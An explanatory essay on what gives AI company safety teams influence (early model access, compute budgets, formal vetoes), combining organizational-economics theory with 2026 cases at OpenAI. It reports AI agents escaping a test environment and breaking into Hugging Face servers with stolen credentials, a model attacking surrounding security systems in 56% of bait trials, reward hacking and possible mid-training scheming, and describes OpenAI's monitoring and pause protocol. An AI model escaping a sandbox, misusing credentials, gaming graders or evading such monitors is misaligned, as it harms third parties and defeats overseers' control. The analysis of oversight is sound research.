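# How access to models, compute and training decisions shapes the influence of AI safety teams

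## How frontier models are built and where safety staff take part

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system near the limit of what anyone can build at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few other companies make such models and employ safety teams, whose main job is to find, study or reduce harmful behaviour or dangerous capabilities in the company's models. These teams differ in whom they report to, what they may decide, how early they get to see a model, and how much computing power they have to study it.

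According to one view, a safety team's influence comes more from access and resources than from its place in the organization chart. Access means the practical ability to use or inspect a model, its training records or the computers it runs on, whatever a person's rank. Formal authority is a recognized right to decide, approve or block, which a company writes into a policy, charter or job description. People can have one without the other. An engineer may be able to read every record of a training run without having the right to stop it, and a board that has that right may hear of a problem weeks late. An essay from the think tank Brookings suggests that, across the industry, power over AI may similarly lie with the people who build it rather than the executives above them. Organizational theorists have made similar arguments for decades.

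The view needs careful wording, or it becomes true by definition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, applied a version of it to outside testers in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), arguing that their work may achieve little if they lack access, have too few resources, or produce findings that carry little weight in decisions. But carrying weight in decisions is more or less what influence means. A testable version has to name conditions that can be checked separately, such as whether the team got the model before launch, how much computing power it had, and whether its members helped to choose the training data and the scoring rules.

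Computing power, or compute, is the number of chips multiplied by the time they are in use. Training, running and testing models all use the same supply of chips, so safety research competes for them with work to improve the next model.

Some safety staff work in a central team, which has its own head and may run projects across several models. Others belong to the teams that build a particular model and work with the engineers on its data, training or tests.

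### Architecture and data

Before training a model, its builders choose an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output), a size, and the text, code and images the model will learn from. Changing the architecture after the main training has begun usually means starting over and paying for the compute again.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, shows why safety staff might want to be present this early. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had built part of Astra with recurrent depth, or looped transformers. Such a model sends its intermediate results through the same layers several times before it produces any text, which can make it considerably more efficient but may also make it harder to monitor. People and monitoring software look for signs of trouble in the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem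 before it answers or acts. The more work a model does inside its layers, the less of it may appear in that text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", according to the technology news site TNW (2026). OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra was "less monitorable", as a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) noted. It remains unclear how much of the loss in monitorability came from the architecture. A safety team that learns of such a design at the planning stage can train small trial models and measure how readable their reasoning stays, whereas a team that first sees the model in final testing can take the same measurement only after the company has paid to train it.

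Choices about training data and model size also affect safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download, warns that hostile material in the training data can undermine a model's safety training. People who download a model can also remove its safeguards, and the resulting increase in dangerous capability grows with the model's size. The framework therefore recommends that developers estimate this increase before they settle on a size.

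### Pretraining

In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in its data through small adjustments to its internal numbers after each error. A training run is one continuous process of this kind, and it can last weeks or months. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at one point in training. Staff can test a checkpoint while the run continues, or go back to it if something breaks.

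During pretraining, the builders decide how to mix and filter the data and when to stop. What the model has learned is hard to remove afterwards, so safety staff have a reason to act before or during the run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of changing pretraining so that the model learns less about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper's main point is that a system is safe because its developers made careful decisions throughout, and that good behaviour in a final test cannot replace those decisions. It borrows this point from engineering fields such as aviation, where firing birds at a propeller is only one step in a long argument that the aircraft is safe. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI partly credited "pre-training interventions" for Astra's better adherence to safety restrictions but did not describe them.

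### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Engineers usually train it first on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often software) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Engineers therefore have to decide which tasks to set, what simulated environments to use, and what earns a high score. If the grader is poorly designed, the model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

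When that happens in the middle of a run, the developer has roughly two choices, as Apollo Research explained in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026). The engineers can repair the grader and restart from a checkpoint saved before the trouble, which loses the compute spent since, or they can continue the run and add training data meant to overwrite the bad habit. Any single patch may be reasonable, but Apollo worries that a developer who repeatedly responds to alarming thoughts by adding examples of nicer-looking ones may only teach the model to change what it writes.

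The timing of safety tests matters because a tendency to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while deceiving the developers, could appear halfway through training and no longer be visible by the end. Only someone who tested the intermediate checkpoints would catch it. Nobody has yet found a full-blown case, and Apollo Research called itself "very uncertain" on this point. But some evidence suggests that late checkpoints are harder to interpret. In joint research with Apollo, OpenAI found that by the end of one phase of RL, the model reasoned so elaborately about how it might be graded that the researchers struggled to tell whether it believed it was being tested.

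Safety staff can write graders, test the training tasks for loopholes, read samples of the chain of thought and argue for going back to an earlier checkpoint, but they may not have time. Apollo, an outside organization that hopes to carry out such assessments itself, has the impression that the staff who do this work during model development are "very rushed and resource-constrained".

### Internal use

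Companies use their models internally to write code and run experiments, often long before release. Someone has to decide who may use the model, which tools and how much internet access it gets, and how to monitor it. The company can change these settings in an afternoon, but it can't undo what the model has already done to a real system.

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, models that act on their own with software tools, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Internal protections appear to be patchy across the industry. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), said that companies had often not switched on their safeguards for in-house use.

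OpenAI described changes to its monitoring in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its earlier monitoring focused on internal use of its best models and on its main RL runs, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more compute. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

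A safety team in this position has access, compute and formal authority. That is probably good for safety, but it makes it hard to tell from this case which of the three matters most.

### Testing and the release decision

Before release, staff test the finished or nearly finished model for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. Many companies have set thresholds in advance. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, when a model crosses one, the developer adds protections, checks how well they work and judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training or release the model.

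Astra is a public example of this process. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. A model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. By 1 September, the company had concluded that Astra met the definition.

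Safety staff can contribute here by designing the right test. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had been running at the time and placed bait around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of trials in one version of the test. OpenAI recorded no attempts by Astra.

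Late testing delays the launch for as long as the tests take, which puts the testers under pressure to finish. It can also miss what happened earlier. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

The release decision determines whether, how and under what conditions people may use a model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). OpenAI, for example, released Astra but at first limited access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. A company can still add filters or withdraw a model after release if it runs the model on its own computers, but not once it has published the model's weights for download.

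### What influence looks like

A safety team's influence is how much its work changes what the company trains, delays, alters or releases. Outsiders can see some signs of influence, such as the company changing or pausing a training run, delaying a release or adding a safeguard. If the company receives a finding and goes ahead regardless, that is a sign that the team lacked influence.

Several of these signs appeared in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and trained the model to refuse more requests. In a set of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)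 suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

None of this shows that a safety team caused the pause. OpenAI does not name the team that asked for it, and the pause came after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers. The break-in might have persuaded executives to pause even without advice from safety staff.

A rival explanation for researchers' influence, which has little to do with access or rank, is that top AI researchers are scarce and companies fear losing them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, traced much of their influence to this scarcity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized, and employees say they helped persuade the company to support regulation. These changes concerned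 politics, not training, but researchers whom a company fears losing may have the same leverage in arguments about a model.

Ignored findings are the hardest sign to observe because the public learns of them only if someone talks. Astra may be an example. In July 2025, around forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, described readable chains of thought as a fragile opportunity for safety. Fourteen months later, OpenAI launched Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor. Public reporting does not establish whether OpenAI's safety staff had advised against the design.

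### Why outsiders see so little

Most of the evidence comes from company documents, leaks and former employees, and each source is biased in its own way. Companies choose what to publish. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relayed a WIRED report that OpenAI had grown "more guarded" about unwelcome findings from its economists. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 after leading a policy team there, complained of tightening limits on what he could publish. Even a candid company has trouble proving its claims about a training run, because doing so would mean disclosing trade secrets.

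People who leave can speak more freely, but dissatisfied employees are more likely to publish criticism of their employer when they go. Their statements also vary in how specific they are. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that the company had promised a fifth of its compute, wrote on resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", according to CNN (2024). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a letter that gave no clear reason. Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he had not been its head of safety.

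Safety staff who stay may have reason to be careful. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts, and outsiders cannot tell which is right.

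Independent testers fill part of the gap. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier reviews. But in April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute could not verify the final safeguards of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that this left the public with only the company's word. In November six people from Apollo Research began a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, covering training, evaluations and in-house use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they have the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the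 pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers.

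## Why information and resources can matter more than formal position

The head of an AI company can usually stop any training run but doesn't have time to read the records of every run. Managers in ordinary firms have the same problem. Much of what economists and sociologists have written about it explains why people without formal authority often get the decisions they want.

### Informed subordinates and busy superiors

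*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control of it. Top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve whatever the company's divisions propose.

The model has a superior and a subordinate, who must choose one project out of several or do nothing. At first neither knows what any project is worth. Each can investigate, and an investigation reveals either everything or nothing. Some projects would do so much harm that nobody would want to pick one blindly. When the superior keeps the right to decide, the expected payoffs are

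$$u_P = E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A = E \beta b + (1-E)\,e\,b - g_A(e)$$

Here $u_P$ is the payoff of the superior (the "principal") and $u_A$ that of the subordinate (the "agent"). The other symbols are:

- $E$ is the chance that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and $e$ is the subordinate's chance of learning it.
- $B$ is the profit the superior gets from the project that suits the superior best. $b$ is the benefit, such as a better career or easier work, that the subordinate gets from his or her own favourite.
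- $\alpha$ is the fraction of $B$ that the superior can expect if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead. $\beta$ is the fraction of $b$ that the subordinate can expect if the superior's favourite goes ahead. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and higher values mean that the two people want more similar things.
- $g_P(E)$ and $g_A(e)$ are the costs of investigating, which climb ever more steeply as the chance of success rises.

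With probability $E$, the superior knows the payoffs and picks the project worth $B$. With probability $(1-E)e$, only the subordinate knows them and recommends his or her own favourite, which the superior accepts, expecting $\alpha B$. If neither knows the payoffs, no project goes ahead and both get zero, minus the cost of investigating.

It makes sense for a superior to accept the recommendation even when they know the subordinate has other aims. Accepting earns $\alpha B$ on average, while doing nothing earns zero and choosing blindly could be disastrous. The superior could overrule the subordinate but doesn't know of a better option.

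Subordinates more often decide in practice when their superiors are overloaded. The superior investigates until the burden of a little more investigation equals its expected benefit, $(1-e\alpha)B = g_P'(E)$, where $E$ is the superior's effort and $e$ the subordinate's. An executive who oversees twenty teams has less time for each, so investigating is a greater burden and $E$ is lower. The subordinate's condition is $(1-E)b = g_A'(e)$. When $E$ falls, the superior is less likely to interfere, so the subordinate has more reason to investigate and $e$ rises. Urgency also helps the subordinate. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who can start checking only once a proposal arrives will check less if the product will soon be obsolete. Frontier models fit this case fairly well.

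Suppose, with invented numbers, that an executive understands 20% of the decisions about a model and the staff understand 70%. The executive's preference then settles 20% of cases. The staff's preference settles 70% of the remaining 80%, or 56%. If the executive gives the staff the right to decide, the payoffs become

$$u_P^d = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)E B - g_P(E)$$

$$u_A^d = e\,b + (1-e)E\beta b - g_A(e)$$

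where $d$ stands for delegation. As long as nobody changes how hard they investigate, the staff now get their way in 70% of cases instead of 56%. The difference of 14 percentage points is $E \times e$, the chance that both sides know what is at stake. Formal authority matters only in those cases, since otherwise the uninformed side goes along with the informed one.

The theory doesn't automatically favour safety teams. The engineers who build a model will often propose the next training run or the launch date, and they probably know the most about the model, which makes them the informed subordinates. A safety team that has a veto but first sees the model a week before launch is closer to the uninformed superior. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to approve what is put before them if they get involved only once the document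 is finished.

A veto may also make the engineers less forthcoming. In the model, a subordinate whom the superior can overrule gains from telling the superior more only if $\beta > e$, where $\beta$ is the subordinate's expected share from the superior's choice and $e$ is the subordinate's own chance of finding a good project. When the two want very different things, $\beta$ is low and the subordinate keeps quiet. A subordinate who holds the right to decide can share information without the risk of being overruled. Engineers who expect a safety team to block their work might therefore share more if the team can only advise. But the model also implies that people investigate harder when nobody can overrule them, so a veto could make the safety team more diligent. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the engineers and the safety team agree to begin with.

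Real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate can mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, people who expect to lose may not make the proposal at all. If a company has never overruled its safety team, the team may be persuasive, or it may have stopped objecting. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whom people in the organization court. That might work better in an AI company, where one could check whether engineers ask the safety team for advice before a training run starts or go to it only when a policy requires its signature.

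### Access to a critical resource

Employees can gain power from things other than information. Economists had mostly traced power inside firms to ownership, because no contract covers every event, and the owner of a machine or building decides how to use it when something unforeseen happens. Rajan and Zingales (1998), in *Power in a Theory of the Firm*, proposed that a firm can also give people power by regulating who has access to a critical resource, and that this may work better than giving them ownership. An employee with access gains power mainly by making the right investment, such as learning skills that are valuable alongside that resource, whereas an owner has power regardless, and ownership can weaken the incentive to specialize.

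The resource may be a person. *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, a later paper by Rajan and Zingales, gives the example of the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors who were unhappy with the agency's direction tried to curb the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. The investors had the legal rights of owners, but much of the agency's value depended on Saatchi, because colleagues and clients had built their work around him.

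For an AI safety team, the critical resources are the models and the compute needed to study them. A researcher who works with a model's checkpoints for months learns where it tends to fail and builds tests suited to it. A new hire, or an outside evaluator who gets two weeks with the finished model, can't easily reproduce that knowledge. Early access may therefore make a team harder to replace as well as better informed.

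Whoever grants access can usually take it away, so the executives who control the computer accounts and the chips keep part of the power. Specialized knowledge also gives employees leverage only if the company would miss it. When Saatchi left, clients followed him, but if a safety researcher resigns, the launch may go ahead on schedule. The scarcity of top AI researchers, which Curi described, gives safety staff some protection, but probably less than it gives the people who make models more capable.

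### Solving other departments' problems

Sociologists also asked why some departments have more influence than others at the same level. Hickson later recalled in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* that the work began with a textbook footnote about the French sociologist Michel Crozier's idea that power goes to those who can control areas of uncertainty. Hickson, Hinings and three other colleagues at the University of Alberta developed this idea into a theory. *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971) relates a department's power to how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace, and how central it is to the work of others.

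The three conditions have to occur together. A department that handles a difficult problem gains little power if a contractor could do the same, or if nobody else's work depends on the solution. When all three are present, the department controls a "strategic contingency", the theory's term for something other departments need and cannot provide for themselves. *Strategic Contingency*, a page on the business website KBManage, quotes an example from the 1971 paper in which an engineering department has power because it quickly repairs breakdowns that would otherwise interrupt several lines of production.

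The Alberta group tested strategic contingencies theory in small breweries and packaging factories, which they chose because each had the same easily understood set of departments. According to Hickson, the results were clear. Later support was weaker. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version. In that version, how much power a department gains from coping with uncertainty and from the other factors depends on whether it controls something strategic.

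Some sociologists had more basic doubts. Critics had already faulted earlier theories of this type for neglecting how people in organizations actually struggle over power, and Clegg, in *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, argued that such criticisms also applied to the new theory. In an AI company, for example, somebody has to decide which uncertainties are important. If executives regard a competitor's next release as the main uncertainty and a model's hidden goals as a remote one, a safety team can be very good at its work and still have little power. The theory takes that ranking as given, although setting it may be the most important use of power in the company.

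### Who got the money at two universities

University departments compete for budgets under a common administration, much as teams in an AI company compete for compute. Pfeffer and Salancik (1974), in *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, examined 13 years of budgets for 29 departments at the University of Illinois. They looked at each department's share of general funds, which administrators could distribute more freely than restricted funds.

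To measure power, the researchers asked each department head to rate every department, including their own, on an eight-point scale. They also counted the departments' seats on university committees. The ratings agreed fairly well with total committee seats, with a correlation of about 0.6. Powerful departments received a larger share of the general funds even after the researchers allowed for workload, national rank and number of faculty. Workload also had a clear effect of its own.

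In a companion paper, the same two researchers examined where the power came from. A department's reputation for power correlated strongly with the proportion of its faculty supported by restricted funds, such as outside research grants (0.76), but only weakly with the amount of undergraduate teaching it did (0.14). Power also mattered more when resources were scarce. Reputation for power had a correlation of 0.58 with the allocation of graduate fellowships, which department heads considered the scarcest and most critical of the resources they ranked, but only 0.15 with that of summer faculty fellowships, which they considered much less critical.

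Compute is both scarce and critical in an AI company, so power probably weighs heavily in how the company divides it. This makes it harder to test whether resources give a team influence. A department at Illinois could bring in grants, gain power, and then use it to obtain more money. A safety team with plenty of compute may likewise have received it because executives already listened to the team. The compute would then be a result of the team's influence as well as a cause, and comparing teams with more and less compute would exaggerate its effect on influence.

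The Illinois results also contain evidence that formal authority matters. A seat on the university research board, which made some of the allocation decisions itself, seems to have counted for more than a general reputation for power. The strongest correlation in the companion paper, 0.90, was between board seats and graduate fellowships. Controlling for objective criteria lowered that correlation only to 0.83, but lowered the one for reputation from 0.58 to 0.25.

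Hills and Mahoney (1978) found a different pattern in 30 budget units at the University of Minnesota between 1964 and 1975. When money was plentiful, increases depended mainly on a unit's previous budget and its workload. In the lean years from 1971 to 1974, having an outside advisory board was the strongest positive influence. Committee seats didn't help in either period, but none of the committees allocated money; some recommended policy. Taken together, the two studies may mean that a seat helps when the committee makes decisions. A safety team would probably gain little from a seat on a committee that only gives advice, and may do better with outside allies when compute is short.

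### Combining access and authority

A simple model illustrates how access can outweigh authority. Suppose a team's influence is the chance that it finds a serious flaw multiplied by the chance that the finding changes the company's decision.

Suppose one safety team has a veto but gets the model late, while another has early access but no veto. The team with the veto finds 20% of serious flaws and always prevails when it finds one, so its influence is $0.20 \times 1 = 0.20$. The team with early access finds 70% of serious flaws and executives heed it 60% of the time, so its influence is $0.70 \times 0.60 = 0.42$, more than twice as much. The team with the veto would have more influence if executives heeded the other team less than about 29% of the time, because $0.20 / 0.70 \approx 0.29$.

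A team with both early access and a veto scores 0.70. We can also add a team with neither, assuming executives heed it 60% of the time too.

| | No veto | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Late access | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Early access | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The veto adds 0.08 to the influence of a team with late access and 0.28 to that of a team with early access. Early access adds 0.30 without a veto and 0.50 with one. Because the formula multiplies access and authority, they are what economists call complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, the right to decide changes the outcome with probability $E \times e$, so it is worth nothing to a side that never learns anything.

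Whether access or authority matters more depends on the company. In the example, early access makes the team 3.5 times as likely to find a flaw, while a veto makes a finding about 1.7 times as likely to change the decision, so access adds more to the team's influence. In a company where executives acted on only one finding in ten, a veto would multiply a team's influence by ten and would be the better thing to ask for.

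The formula also treats the two chances as independent, which they probably aren't. A flaw found early takes less work to fix, so executives may act on early findings more often, which would make early access more valuable than the table shows. A veto might reduce the chance of finding a flaw if engineers respond by sharing less. With the numbers above, though, the early team would be worse off with a veto only if its detection rate fell from 70% to below 42%.

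The formula also leaves out false alarms. It measures how far a team can change decisions but doesn't measure how often the changes are improvements. A team that always prevails will prevail even when it is wrong, and each mistaken delay costs the company money and loses the team some goodwill.

### Where the theories fit safety teams badly

These theories come from settings where most departments help to produce something. A safety team often recommends delaying production or not producing at all, which weakens several of the arguments above.

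In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy superior follows a subordinate who recommends a project because the alternative is to do nothing and earn nothing. A safety team that opposes a launch, however, is recommending the inaction the superior hoped to avoid. The executive may also hear from two informed groups of subordinates, the engineers who want to launch and the safety staff who want to wait, and have to choose between them without time to investigate. If the engineers' aims are closer to the executive's own (a higher $\alpha$ in the model), the executive has a reason to side with them.

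Informal power also tends to go to those who can deal with an organization's current problems. Salancik and Pfeffer, in *Who Gets Power--and How They Hold onto It*, see this as an advantage because it helps align the organization with the realities it faces. They argue that formal authority, regulations and centralized control tend to shield it from those realities. This seems right for departments that deal with current customers or costs. But some of the dangers that safety teams study have not yet caused harm, and a company under commercial pressure may not see them as a problem. A formal rule could then be useful because it stays in force when nobody is worried, although Salancik and Pfeffer distrust formal rules for this insulation from current concerns.

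The theory of Hickson and colleagues probably fits safety teams worst. In it, engineers gain power by repairing breakdowns that everyone has noticed. Safety testers often report a problem that nobody had noticed, which leaves the rest of the company more uncertain. Even a careful and important finding may not solve anything for the engineers who receive it. Bank risk officers, whose job includes turning down profitable business, are in a similar position. A team that mostly causes delay may control nothing that others need, even if it has early access to the model and plenty of compute.

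Some safety work gives other teams what they need. Engineers want graders that a model cannot cheat, since reward hacking spoils the training run as well as the model's behaviour. Customers and governments may refuse a model without credible test results, so sales staff may depend on the people who can supply those results. If OpenAI could not end its RL pause in the summer of 2026 until its new monitoring worked, the people who built that monitoring had leverage over every model team that staff who only advised a longer pause would have lacked.

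## Compute budgets and OpenAI's 20% promise

Most technical safety work needs chips, including OpenAI's new monitoring. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether extra compute for safety should come from serving paying customers or from research on the next model, and mentions a proposal to guarantee safety research a minimum share. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to one kind of safety research, and less than a year later it dissolved the team that expected most of the benefit. This is probably the best-documented dispute over a safety team's compute, although much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

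### What safety teams use compute for

To check a model for dangerous capabilities, staff run it on a set of tasks, usually several times because its answers vary, and may let it work for hours with software tools. Running a model, as opposed to training it, is called inference. One evaluation uses far less compute than training a frontier model, but the total grows with the number of checkpoints, tasks and repetitions.

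Other questions require training new models. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, interviewed Leike shortly after OpenAI announced his new team. Leike planned to deliberately train some models to be misaligned, meaning they would pursue goals their developers didn't want, and to see whether the team's methods could detect them. The goals would be harmless, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Leike wanted to know how hard it is to produce a model that lies consistently, and how many hints it needs. The researchers would learn little from one such model, so they would probably have to train many, with different goals and different amounts of help.

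Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can also use a lot of compute. OpenAI's researchers had published a method that used GPT-4 to explain every neuron, or small unit of calculation, in the older model GPT-2. They showed GPT-4 what activated a neuron, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of what the neuron responded to, and language models scored the explanation. Leike acknowledged that most of the explanations weren't very good, but he thought researchers had to understand both the fine detail and the whole model, and that they could do so only by automating the work.

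The team's main plan depended on compute even more. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) about as well as a human, and then run it at scale. Leike pointed out that adding more of these automated researchers would only require buying more chips. He was also willing to use the chips inefficiently. Breaking research into small tasks that people could check might make the system less capable than training it on whole projects. A company selling a less capable system would lose customers to its competitors, but a system for internal research only had to be useful and trustworthy.

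A team with few chips can read transcripts, design graders and experiment on small models, but it can't run thousands of automated researchers or test whether methods that work on small models also work on frontier ones. Compute isn't always the obstacle, though. Leike's team tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough, so running more copies probably wouldn't have helped.

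Leike also described how better measurements could change a company's decision. In his example, a company has a model that is probably safe, and each week of delay costs it a billion dollars, a figure he made up. A few experts are still worried and ask for a week to investigate. Their tests are inconclusive, so they ask for another week, while the pressure to launch builds. Leike thought the solution was to become very good at measuring how aligned a model is. Compute would help a safety team do that, and executives would find a clear result harder to dismiss than a vague worry. This is probably the most direct way for compute to give a safety team influence.

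### How companies ration chips

According to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter in 2024. Between budget meetings, researchers with new projects could ask for "flex" compute, extra time on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that train and run AI models. A team therefore needed executives' support four times a year, and again whenever a project outgrew its budget.

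Google's researchers also compete for chips, according to *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. Google Brain, one of two AI labs the company merged in 2023, used to give each researcher credits to buy chips at prices that moved with demand. Researchers pooled their credits and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on vacation. Google still keeps some compute for individual researchers, but less is available when it is training a large model. Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, said a large training run in 2024 led the company to pause some research projects for about three months. Some people abandoned their work as a result.

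Many of the people who lost out on compute were trying to make models more capable. Dai noticed that Gemini, Google's main model, couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He wanted to improve its understanding of images, concluded he would never get enough compute for this work at Google, and left to found a company. Ioannis Antonoglou, who had worked on Gemini, thought Google was giving too little compute to the training that follows pretraining. He left in 2024 and co-founded a startup because he believed in reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of building frontier models.

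Cloud customers compete with researchers for the same chips. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the company was "compute constrained in the near term", while its cloud business had a contract backlog of more than $460 billion. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reported in August 2026 that some researchers still couldn't get the chips they needed for ambitious projects. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers, according to the research group Epoch AI. Extra compute for safety therefore either adds to their rental bill or is taken from other work.

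A safety team's shortage of compute therefore does not by itself show that the company has singled it out. Testing for that means comparing it with other teams that requested similar amounts of compute for research with a distant payoff. If executives rejected most requests from all these teams, the cause would be a general lack of chips, but if they rejected mainly the safety team's requests, they probably valued its work less. No company appears to have published the records needed for this comparison.

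Rationing can also affect what researchers study. People at Google who want more compute often pick short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini, Dai said. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023 and now studies the inner workings of models at the startup Goodfire, described "the carrot of compute and promo" for joining the big training run. Those who stay out of it may get no chips. A safety team under similar pressure has a reason to work on graders that help the next model and to put off research on hidden goals. The team might gain influence over that model, but the company's product plans would largely determine what it studied.

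### Compute for required monitoring

A large safety budget doesn't necessarily leave a team free to choose its research. OpenAI's new safety monitoring, for example, adds roughly 20% in compute overhead, though OpenAI noted that this varies substantially between kinds of work. The company requires the monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and whenever Astra runs with tools. An OpenAI spokesperson described the overhead as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

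This figure is a percentage of the inference that OpenAI monitors, not of the company's total compute, though it is easy to confuse with the 2023 promise. If a company used 100 units of compute, for example, and 30 of them went to running models under monitoring, the monitoring would take another 6 of the 100, or 6% of the total. Even if the company did nothing except run models and monitor them, monitoring would take only a sixth of its compute, or 20 of every 120 units.

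The amount of required monitoring depends mainly on how much other teams use the models. Suppose a safety team has a compute budget of 12 units, with 10 for required monitoring and 2 for research of its own choice. If the company doubles its use of the models, monitoring needs 20 units and the budget rises to 22. The team's budget has almost doubled, but it still has only 2 units for research of its own choice.

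The team does have some discretion within the 20 units. It designs the detectors and decides how suspicious a case must look before the more compute-intensive investigators examine it. Monitoring also produces records of real misbehaviour, which researchers can study. If the staff reduce the compute a detector needs, they might be able to use what they save for research, or the company might take the chips back. OpenAI hasn't explained which would happen. One advantage of required monitoring is that executives can't cut it in a busy quarter as easily as they can cut funding for open-ended research, because they would have to change the rule or stop running the models.

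OpenAI also gave safety research priority after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It stopped many research workloads until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment workloads first. It did not disclose how much compute these workloads received once they were running again. OpenAI needed evidence of alignment before it could end its pause in training, so the priority may reflect the company's wish to resume training as much as the safety staff's influence.

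### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. It aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Leike. Most members of the earlier alignment team joined.

In the spring of 2023, Sam Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize for alignment research and began to argue for a team inside OpenAI, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow and Marantz estimated that the compute OpenAI then promised might be worth more than a billion dollars. Leike told them that the promise "was a pretty effective retention tool".

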